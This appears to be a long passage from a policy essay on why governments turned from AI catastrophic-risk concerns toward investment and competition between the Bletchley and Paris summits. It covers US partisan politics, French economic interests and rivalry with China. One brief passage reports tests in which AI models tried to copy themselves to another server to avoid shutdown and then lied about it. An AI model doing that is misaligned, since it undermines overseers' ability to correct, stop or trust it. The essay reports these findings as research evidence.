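The clearest Republican attack on the warnings of catastrophe came before the order. In September 2023 Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" in the news. In the committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, he accused the Biden administration of having "embraced doomsday AI scenarios as justification for expanded federal regulation". He objected to proposals for licensing, a new regulator and mandatory impact assessments, and suggested pausing regulation rather than AI.

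This is good evidence for the backlash claim. A few months after the letters, Cruz, an influential politician, was reacting both to the framing and to the demands he thought were based on it. But he would probably have opposed regulation without the warnings. In the same statement he praised the light rules Congress had chosen for the internet in the 1990s, worried about the burden on start-ups, and said he had been warning since 2016 about losing the lead in AI to China.

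By July 2024 Cruz had a fuller theory. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described companies that exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud a new bureaucracy that protects them from competition. He called this regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve established firms. He mocked the idea that this bureaucracy would save people from disinformation, bias, climate change and even the annihilation of the human race. This looks like a negative radical flank effect, in which Cruz used the most extreme fear on the list to make the others sound silly, but it is hard to be sure because he disliked several of the other concerns anyway.

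House Republicans focused on the reporting duty and on Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to impose it. The act gives presidents special powers to secure critical goods in a war or national emergency. Axios (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, attacked Biden's use of it in December 2023. At a hearing the following March, Nancy Mace, who chaired a subcommittee on technology, asked what AI developers' reports had to do with defence production. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she said that the new powers had no logical end date and that twenty state attorneys general thought the powers lacked legal authority. She also argued that forcing companies to share sensitive data could deter newcomers and cause America to lose its lead over China. But she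 welcomed the provisions that strengthened the government's own AI workforce.

House Republicans did attack the provision that dealt with catastrophic risk, but as an abuse of presidential power. They might have accepted a stretched reading of the law if they had thought the danger was urgent. That suggests the warnings had failed to persuade them, not that the warnings had provoked them. Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank who testified at the hearing, used the word "backlash" about the later promise of repeal in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He meant a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law "by executive decree".

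Trump also cited censorship. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel the order on his first day in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had already used AI for censorship. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party said it would instead support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing.

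A Republican would much more naturally apply the phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" to the order's section on equity than to its duty to report tests for bioweapons. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told TIME that if Trump's campaign really regarded the national security safeguards as radical liberal ideas, every American should be concerned. There was little sign that voters had asked for repeal, and Fortune (2024) reported that AI was not yet a top concern for them.

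Republican politicians were not united against policy on catastrophic risk either. In April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of frontier AI. King's office described the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks (*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). Romney told Roll Call (2024) that he wanted to restrict the kinds of actions that could lead to existential consequences.

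In December, after Trump had won, the same senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024)). They had removed everything that a Republican might call left-wing and put "dominance" in the title. They still attracted only two Republicans, one of whom, Romney, retired from the Senate two weeks later, so the equity provisions can't have been the only obstacle.

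### The revocation and the order that replaced it

Trump kept his promise in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's actions and listed the AI order fifty-ninth. He justified the revocations by complaining about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI. He also revoked Biden's orders on prescription drug costs, Covid testing, pay equity, the president's council of science advisers and the line of succession at the Department of Agriculture.

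If the existential-risk framing had caused the turn against AI safety in Washington, Republicans should have been less harsh on comparable Biden policies that lacked it. The list shows little sign that they were. Nobody had promoted these policies by warning of human extinction, and they fared no better than the AI order.

Even so, Trump's officials did not reject AI policy merely because Biden had signed it. In his last days in office, Biden issued an order that set aside federal land for AI data centres. Trump left it off the list and told reporters that he liked the idea, according to *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025). Republicans also objected to something in the 2023 order itself, which they had singled out in their platform six months earlier.

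The order that replaced Biden's gives a fair idea of Trump's objections to it. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on 23 January, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", made American dominance the aim of policy and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), adds that Biden's order burdened companies and gave government unnecessary control over AI. Neither document mentions exaggerated warnings, extinction or loss of control.

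Biden had worried that AI would deepen discrimination, while Trump worried that it had political opinions built into it, a concern Brookings called the inverse of Biden's. Fortune (2025) connected the new order with complaints about "woke AI" from Elon Musk, who was by then advising Trump.

Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind only what stood in the way of American dominance, so some testing of dangerous capabilities could continue.

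Trump was also returning to an earlier Republican policy. The fact sheet traces his approach to executive orders he signed in 2019 and 2020. In testimony on Biden's order, the libertarian Cato Institute said the first Trump administration had focused on innovation and reducing barriers to AI, while Biden was laying the groundwork for regulation. Trump therefore favored light regulation before ChatGPT and the letters of 2023. The warnings did not create that preference, though they may have strengthened it, as Cruz's speeches suggest.

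### The comparison with Britain

Britain also changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits, but the incoming party had promised to do more about frontier AI than the outgoing one. Sunak had not proposed a law, while Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, said Labour would legally require AI companies to share test results, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Labour kept the safety institute and later renamed it.

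The backlash claim does not easily explain Labour's position. If Sunak's talk of extinction had repelled politicians, Labour had good reason to say so when it ran against him. Instead, it proposed to go further than he had. A Conservative had founded the institute and Labour wanted to strengthen it, so AI safety did not become associated with one party in Britain as it had in America. The effect of a change of government depended on which party took over and what it already thought about AI safety.

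In January 2025 Labour published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mostly about growth. Introducing it, Kyle wrote that Britain had a responsibility to lead in seizing the opportunities of AI, "as we have done on AI safety". In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the emphasis on growth back through several governments. They note that Boris Johnson's government had already set out a ten-year plan in 2021 to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and that Labour had still not passed the regulation it had promised.

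The bill would have required companies to give their models to the institute for testing. Ministers repeatedly put it off for fear of how the Trump administration would react, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. In July 2025 Twycross was still describing legislation as an ambition. If that report is right, the American election explains some of Britain's caution as well as America's own change of policy.

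Britain's refusal to sign in Paris is harder to interpret. The Labour government said the statement was too weak on security, but one Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". If the MP was right, the American election influenced that decision too.

### Where the election falls short

France kept the same president, and Macron's government had dropped "safety" from the summit's title eight months before Trump took office. The partisan explanation therefore accounts for the American decision, and perhaps part of the British one, but not the French agenda that the other two governments were responding to.

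The partisan explanation is also incomplete in Washington. The election explains why Republicans could reverse Biden's policy, but not why they wanted to reverse this part of it while keeping his data centres. Leicht argued that this was because safety had become associated with Democrats. Biden strengthened that association by putting bioweapons tests and tenant screening in the same executive order, and he could have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

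But the warnings may have helped put the reporting duty in the order. Biden signed it five months after the extinction statement, and its definition of what companies had to report included models that deceive their overseers. If the warnings influenced that choice, they contributed indirectly to the provision that House Republicans attacked most. Even then, those Republicans were calling Biden's use of emergency powers overreach, and he could have asked Congress to require the same reports.

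Republicans may also have taken their view of the order from people outside government. In December 2023 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests heavily in AI, criticised attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the computing thresholds. He said his firm would support candidates who agreed with it. If investors like him shaped the party's position, the election only gave power to people who had already made up their minds, and the warnings could still have influenced them before 2025.

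## The economic explanation: hosts wanted investment and access

A simpler explanation is that each host used its summit to promote the AI industry it had or hoped to have. This would explain why France wanted a different kind of summit from Britain's, which an election can't. Britain, the home of Google DeepMind, could hope to become the place where the world tests its most powerful models. France and India had less to gain from a meeting about the dangers of a few mostly American systems. On this view, France didn't need to be provoked into changing the subject. The French case is the best documented, and it begins about two weeks after Bletchley.

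### The fight over foundation models

France signed the Bletchley Declaration at the start of November 2023. On 18 November, in the last weeks of negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, it took a position that was hard to reconcile with that signature. The European Parliament wanted the Act to bind the companies that build foundation models (large models, such as GPT-4, that developers adapt to many different tasks). In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany instead called for those companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

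The compulsory part of their scheme was a model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct themselves, governments could consider penalties after studying what had gone wrong. The three also rejected a two-tier system, which would have set stricter rules for the most powerful models.

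They argued that the risks of AI come from how people apply it, not from the technology itself. At Bletchley, the same three governments had agreed in writing that the danger came from the models' capabilities. If the technology carries no inherent risk, governments have little reason to single out frontier AI.

Germany, France and Italy gave economic reasons for their agreement on AI regulation. They said they wanted European companies to be able to compete in the "global race of AI". Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023).

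Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, suspected that the French and German governments had particular companies in mind. The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, a local AI firm backed by SAP and Bosch. France had Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O handled its lobbying. He was an ally of Macron and had been his digital minister until 2022. Meyer inferred the motive from who stood to gain, and had no document showing that either company wrote the policy. But the inference is natural, because the duties that France opposed would have fallen directly on Mistral.

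The people who had warned of AI catastrophe were on the other side of this fight. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the March 2023 letter, argued publicly with O over whether a former minister should lobby on his old portfolio. So by the end of 2023, people close to Macron knew those giving the warnings as opponents in a dispute about money and law. This could have led to a backlash. But the three governments objected to untested rules and administrative burdens, and they could have objected to such rules even if nobody had connected them with extinction.

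### The commission that sketched the summit

In September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, the French government set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI. Its members, who all sat in a personal capacity, included O, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, and Meta's Yann LeCun. The commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, appeared in March 2024.

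Most of the commission's report is about growth. The commission estimated that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's annual output after ten years, and calculated that investment in AI was twenty times greater in the United States than in France. It asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, a €10 billion investment fund and a drive to make France a major location for computing power. Without such an effort, it said, the country would "risk losing control of our future". The commission meant France losing control of its economy to the United States and China, whereas at Bletchley loss of control had meant people losing control of machines.

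The members also answered the warnings of 2023 in a chapter called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". They wrote that today's AI would not end humanity and that existential threats were hypothetical and might never materialise. They said these threats called for vigilance and for a French capacity to test the most advanced systems, but could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

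In that chapter, the commission describes the extinction statement, but its footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. This may only be a careless footnote, but if a national commission confused the two texts after 600 expert hearings, other politicians probably did too. A negative radical flank effect requires roughly that kind of confusion.

In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Pouget (2024) wrote that the commission largely dismissed frontier risks as hype. The commission suggested that these risks were being used to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. As one example, it cited Biden's 2023 order, which required American computing providers to report foreigners who trained powerful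 models on their machines. It saw this requirement as an attempt to slow foreign competitors, assist economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget notes that the commission seems to have given little weight to the fact that Biden had also imposed reporting duties on American developers.

The economic explanation and the backlash claim overlap here. France had an economic interest in resisting rules that favoured those already leading in AI, but those rules were proposed as measures against catastrophic risk. In the commission's view, the warnings helped cause the threat to French companies. This is Cruz's complaint about regulatory capture, applied to countries instead of companies.

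The commission supported some regulation. It recommended that France use its summit to found a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. States would share power in it with researchers, companies and civil society. Nothing so ambitious came out of Paris. Perhaps nothing could have, since few governments would have wanted to give half the seats to non-governmental members. Still, the summit ended up much softer on rules than its early planners had proposed. Their economic aims can't fully explain this, because they had those aims from the start.

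### When France fixed the name and the themes

Macron put Bouverot in charge of the summit the same month she delivered the report, according to an AFNU handbook (2025). She carried much of the report over to the summit. The commission had suggested that the summit create new mechanisms for global governance and make progress in four other areas, and by February 2025 those subjects had become its five official themes.

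| Proposed in March 2024 | Planned in July 2024 | Theme in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for developing countries; a fund for AI projects in the public interest | Access to computing power, data and practical training | AI for the public good |
| An international study of AI's effects on jobs | Sharing good practice on retraining and talks with unions | The future of work |
| Open innovation and shared data | A day for start-ups and investors; a weekend on AI and creative work | Innovation and culture |
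| Common standards and testing methods | Published test results; no new voluntary commitments | Safety |
| A World AI Organization with binding standards | A move from voluntary promises to technical standards | Global governance |

The middle column comes from a podcast interview with Bouverot on 19 July 2024, which the Washington AI Network (2024) published. She was already calling the event the AI Action Summit, as the leaders at Seoul had in May, and she said nobody yet knew who would win the American election. Working groups on the five themes had started that summer. France had therefore settled the name at least five months before the election on 5 November and outlined the themes nearly eight months before it. Trump could have influenced only the wording of the final statement and any bargaining that shaped it.

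The podcast host asked Bouverot whether access for poorer countries was the reason for the new name. She replied that the word safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from taking the initiative. She chose "action" because governments had already met twice and needed to show that they were not meeting for the sake of it. She also doubted that a summit about frontier models and red teaming would mean much to ordinary citizens, who she thought would rather hear how AI might detect cancers or change education.

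This is probably the best direct evidence of why the French dropped "safety". Bouverot objected to a focus on risk, which gives the backlash claim some support. But she praised the earlier summits for bringing people together and did not call them alarmist. Her objection would apply to any summit about danger, however soberly the scientists described the danger.

### "A bit of a science fiction moment"

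In an interview published just before the Paris summit, Bouverot said more bluntly that Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when "there was a bit of a science fiction moment". She said the conversation had since moved on. The Paris agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. Asked about that possibility, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today."

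Critics of the summit understandably took this as proof that the organisers had reacted against the warnings. Bouverot was deliberately dismissive. She introduced the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* by promising "a shift from science fiction to reality". Her commission had said much the same a year earlier, so the view was already established among the people who planned the event.

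There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the remark, though. Bouverot blamed the mood of 2023 on ChatGPT and did not mention the people who signed letters. She also denied that France had changed the conversation, saying it was merely happy with where the conversation had gone. She had a point, since on the opening day of the Bletchley summit Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, asked in a London speech whether a faulty algorithm that cost an old man his health plan was not "existential for him". And Bouverot was willing to mention catastrophic concerns herself, as an article she wrote the same month as her remark listed "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises (Bouverot, 2025).

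The timing of Bouverot's remark matters more than its tone. By the time she gave the interview, France had been promoting its AI industry for seven years, had fought the AI Act on Mistral's behalf or at least to its benefit, and had spent almost a year preparing a summit on its own themes. She needed to explain why the summit left out the subject of the first one, and "that was science fiction" was a convenient explanation. Critics who share her view of the warnings take the remark as candour. It is good evidence that the warnings had a poor reputation in Paris and so were easy to drop, but weak evidence that they gave France its agenda.

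Her claim that there was "no evidence" of the risk was already too strong in February 2025. Bengio, whose scientific report the summit received, pointed to artificial tests in which AI models had tried, without success, to copy themselves to another server to avoid being shut down, and had lied about it afterwards.

### Money in Paris and Brussels

At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI and declared that France was "back in the AI race" (UnHerd, 2025). That is more than four times the public spending the commission had requested over five years. The government had also identified 35 sites for data centres. According to a Business France investment brochure, some could take projects of up to a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Macron also used the summit to launch the third phase of France's national AI strategy, according to the national audit office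 (Cour des comptes, 2025).

Before the summit, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI complained that the French were turning it into "a French industry fair". Bouverot may not have objected much to that description. In her July podcast, she had spoken warmly of Choose France, the annual event at Versailles where the government courts foreign companies, and said other countries were asking whether the summit would do something similar for them.

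The European Union was moving in the same direction. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report on European competitiveness that the continent was falling behind the United States and China in technology, partly because of its own regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, came to Paris the following February with a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Bouverot was still citing that sum months later, when she was asked in Context's *Act now to shield children from AI, says French envoy* how to legislate without stifling growth. She also defended European rules that protect citizens. GZERO's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) also linked the change from "safety" to "action" to European leaders' second thoughts about what their early AI laws had done to competitiveness.

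On 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission also gave up on its AI liability directive, saying that it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to win compensation in court. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022, before ChatGPT and before either letter, to address problems such as discriminatory hiring software. Nobody had promoted it as a defence against extinction, so the existential-risk framing can't explain why it failed once Europe began to worry about competitiveness. This is only one bill, and member states had other objections to it, but its failure supports the same conclusion as Trump's long list of revocations.

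### Access for poorer countries, and the summit in Delhi

France could offer access to AI as well as investment. Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model and nowhere near enough computing power to train one. For their governments, the most likely bad outcome is that other people get rich from AI and they don't. Pouget wrote that many countries worried most about missing out on AI's opportunities, which made openness more attractive to them than a discussion of future risks.

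Bouverot said in the podcast that wherever she went, in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe, people wanted to know that they could take part. This would require access to computing power and data, she said, as well as training suited to their own needs. Even the testing institutes founded after Bletchley could seem exclusive, and she said governments without one were left wondering what was going on. Her commission had proposed a "1% AI" mechanism, under which everyone investing heavily in computing power would set aside 1% of it for developing countries.

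The demand suited France, though we need not doubt that it was real. Mistral built its strategy on open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt. It would have a better market in a world that valued openness than in one where Washington and London decided which models were safe. Pouget warned that France would have to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own companies. Tech Policy Press described the broader themes as part of a deliberate French effort to gain independence.

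India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. Trustworthy AI was one of seven headings in the summit's declaration; others included human capital, access for social empowerment, energy efficiency, science and economic growth. Words like "democratising" and "diffusion" stand out in the text, in place of the Bletchley Declaration's "frontier", "catastrophic" and "control". The United States, which had turned down the Paris statement, endorsed the Delhi declaration.

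India had made its own turn well before then. In March 2024, eight months before the American election, its government told companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models, then quickly reversed course when the industry objected to the burden. Delhi therefore fits the economic explanation well, but it is limited evidence by itself, because by 2026 any host would have had the Paris summit as a model, and whatever reputation the warnings had acquired would have reached India too.

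### Why economic interest weighed more in 2025

Governments already wanted to make money from AI in 2023, so economic interest can't explain the later change unless something made that interest stronger. France had had a national strategy since 2018, and at the end of 2021 it announced a second phase, which aimed to spread AI through the economy. Britain started a £100 million programme in April 2023 to get builders, farmers, hauliers and others to use AI, seven months before it hosted a summit about catastrophe.

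Part of the explanation is that France became the host. Its position in November 2023 was already close to its position in February 2025. At Bletchley it was a guest, and it could sign the declaration, add some remarks about the benefits of AI and go back to fighting the AI Act. In Paris it wrote the agenda. Some of governments' apparent loss of interest in catastrophic risk between the two summits therefore reflects the difference between Britain and France.

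France also had more to protect by then. Investors valued Mistral, founded in 2023, at about $2 billion that December and about $6 billion by June 2024. Officials boasted in *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the country had risen from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index in a year and had more than a thousand AI start-ups. By the French commission's count, generative AI start-ups worldwide raised $22 billion in 2023, five times as much as the year before. The AI Act had also gone from a draft to a law, so European companies could now budget for the cost of complying with it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable model three weeks before the summit must have added to the sense that there was a race Europe might still join.

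These changes explain what France put into its summit better than what it took out. A host that wants data centres can include a paragraph on catastrophic risk without giving anything up, and Britain had shown that a government could court AI companies and warn about their products in the same week. France therefore needed another reason to leave the paragraph out. The French planners may simply not have believed in the danger, or they may have hoped to please the new administration in Washington. More has been written about a third possible reason, their suspicion that talk of catastrophe served American companies, which could hardly have arisen if nobody had been talking about catastrophe.

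## The China explanation: rivalry made caution look costly

Economic interest gave governments a reason to court AI companies, and rivalry with China gave them a reason not to slow those companies down, even if they took the dangers seriously. A government that restrains its own developers puts them at a disadvantage immediately. If a rival does not do the same, it may build the dangerous system anyway, leaving the cautious country behind and not much safer. Cruz and Mace used versions of this argument against Biden's policies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later".

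### A race between two countries

The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. Countries A and B each choose either caution or racing. A country that races alone gains 3 points from its lead, and the other loses 3. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also harms both countries. If the danger is modest, each country that races does 1 point of harm to each country. If the danger is catastrophic, the first country to race does 4 points of harm to each, and the second adds only 1 more, because two runaway systems are not much worse than one.

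| What the countries do | A's payoff if the danger is modest | A's payoff if the danger is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are cautious** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only A races** | 2 | −1 |
| **Only B races** | −4 | −7 |
| **Both race** | −2 | −5 |

If the danger is modest, A does better by racing whatever B does (2 instead of 0 if B is cautious, −2 instead of −4 if B races). B reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

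If the danger is catastrophic, A should race only if it expects B to race. If B holds back, racing leaves A a point worse off. There are now two stable outcomes, in which either both countries hold back or both race, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. On these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this second kind, because it might cause a war or produce a system that nobody can control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) instead classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, and only the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for a trust dilemma.

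It also matters who suffers from recklessness. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a race game that Domingos and Han devised for companies. A reckless company earns more in every round whatever its rival does, but it runs a growing risk of losing everything that its rival does not share. A company can therefore protect itself by being careful. A country can't protect itself this way from a pandemic or an AI system that escapes across borders, which is why caution seems to gain it so little.

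According to Abiri, the case for deregulating assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that racing without safeguards leaves the country safer overall. The table's 3 points for the lead depend on the first two assumptions. The table also treats caution as all or nothing, whereas Biden's order mostly required companies to report. If such a rule barely slows a company down, a government can believe it is in a race and still keep the rule.

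### China at the three summits

The summit signatures do not fit the China explanation well. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris but not at Seoul, while the United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul but refused in Paris. A government worried mainly that China would not accept the same limits should have hesitated at Seoul. Instead, Biden's government agreed there to work on thresholds for severe risk, and Trump's government turned down a text in Paris that China had accepted.

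None of these documents bound anyone, though, so China's signature was weak evidence of restraint. *AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said Beijing wanted to help set global AI rules, while Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to AI. Signing the Paris statement also served a purpose for China, because its language on wider access supported that complaint. An American official who saw AI as a contest with China might have thought the signature a reason to stay away, but nobody has said so on the record.

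At home, China regulated AI while trying not to hold its companies back. In July 2023, four months before Bletchley, it issued rules for generative AI, leaving out a general licensing requirement that had appeared in an earlier draft. According to Abiri, the final rules still required security assessments, registration of algorithms and respect for "core socialist values". Many of these rules are about political control, so they are weak evidence of whether China would restrain a dangerous model. But they contradict the common American assumption that Chinese companies could do as they liked.

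### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek described it as "on par" with OpenAI's, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The company said the training had cost less than $6 million. Meyer (2025) reported in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and that some people suspected DeepSeek had used more advanced chips than it admitted.

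Investors panicked a week later, on 27 January. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost about $600 billion in market value (McKenna, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, 2025), and American stocks as a whole lost about $1 trillion. Trump said companies needed to be "laser-focused" on winning, but he also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive" (Fortune, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, 2025).

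David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. He added that the order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" But as Meyer pointed out, China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

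Sacks estimated America's lead over China at three to six months in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. In early 2023, Americans could imagine taking the six-month pause that the March letter requested and still being ahead afterward. If Sacks was right, by January 2025 a pause that China ignored would have used up the whole lead.

The same week, a Fox News host played Sacks a 2023 clip in which Elon Musk said there was some chance that AI would kill everyone. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign site, Sacks replied that AI was a very powerful technology with military uses and that America therefore had to win. He treated a warning about AI's danger as evidence that leading in AI was valuable. This is close to what Landau-Taylor had predicted, although Sacks would surely have wanted America to win even if he hadn't heard the clip.

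Not everyone responded to DeepSeek by calling for deregulation. Rivalry with China was compatible with a good deal of government intervention, as long as it fell mainly on China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China. Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, wanted the United States to "race faster" and to tighten its controls on chip exports. The law firm Mintz (2025) thought Trump might tighten, loosen or keep those controls.

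### How speakers in Paris used the race

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said the United States was the leader in AI and the administration "plans to keep it that way". He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in America with American chips. He warned other countries against technology from authoritarian regimes, such as subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, but did not name China in that passage. His complaints about regulation were mostly about European law and large companies that wanted rules to protect themselves, so China was only part of his case.

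The Europeans were more anxious because they thought they were behind. Macron said "We're in the race" while promoting his investments. He also promised to simplify European rules, saying "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, said her subject was Europe's place in "the global race for AI" and that "global leadership is still up for grabs". She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, then promised to cut red tape.

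Europe was racing against the United States as well as China, so "the China explanation" is a slightly misleading name for its case. Von der Leyen named both countries as the ones said to be ahead, and Macron offered Europe as a third way between them. The logic of the table also applies differently to Europe. If American and Chinese companies are building the most dangerous models, European restraint does little to reduce the danger, so a European government may conclude that caution is pointless even if it has no hope of taking the lead. That argument is hard to separate from the economic one.

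### Rivalry came before the safety summits

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the restrictions in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Britain invited China anyway, and both China and the United States signed the declaration. Even rivalry this severe did not, by itself, prevent a summit about safety.

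The rivalry also predated 2022. Ritchie and colleagues note that the first Trump administration tightened restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese technology companies between 2018 and 2020. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and recommended caution about regulation. Democrats also talked about the race. In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called innovation "our north star" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI.

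Some of the people who warned of AI catastrophe also worried about rivalry with China. Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and told the Senate in July that AI posed extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years. He also argued that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. Evidently, a person could fear both AI and China, and support safety rules without wanting a pause.

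The rivalry therefore explains the turn only if it intensified or governments came to see it differently. There is some evidence for this. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He argues that this favours regulation, because a lead that disappears within months is not worth much sacrifice. Sacks drew the opposite conclusion, that America's lead was too small to risk any delay. They disagree about what a temporary lead is worth, which the figures cannot settle.

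DeepSeek made that gradual change obvious to people who did not follow AI closely. But it came too late to cause most of the decisions associated with Paris. France had settled the summit's name and themes in 2024. Trump had long promised to revoke Biden's order, and he did so on the day R1 came out. He signed the replacement four days before the market fell. When Sacks said DeepSeek had proved Trump right, he was defending a decision Trump had already made.

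The draft Paris statement's omission of catastrophic risk fits the agenda France had been preparing for months, though the draft dates from 30 January, three days after the crash, so someone could have changed it in response. DeepSeek could more easily have influenced the speeches, the final negotiations and the European Commission's decision to drop its AI liability directive. The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* links the divisions in Paris to geopolitical competition and to R1. Its author welcomes the declining influence of "doomsayers" and gives no evidence that DeepSeek changed any government's position.

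### Whether the race was a pretext

Abiri thinks the race argument survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Technology companies have certainly used it for other purposes. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in 2018 included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", in a submission that also complained about state AI laws. Google asked the government to override such laws for frontier models.

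Trump did not always put beating China first, either. On the day of the market crash, he threatened tariffs on chips from Taiwan, where many leading AI companies have theirs made. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that the tariffs and the drive to build AI were "in clear tension", because tariffs would make data centres much more expensive. Trump also had reasons unrelated to China for revoking Biden's order, such as his complaints about censorship.

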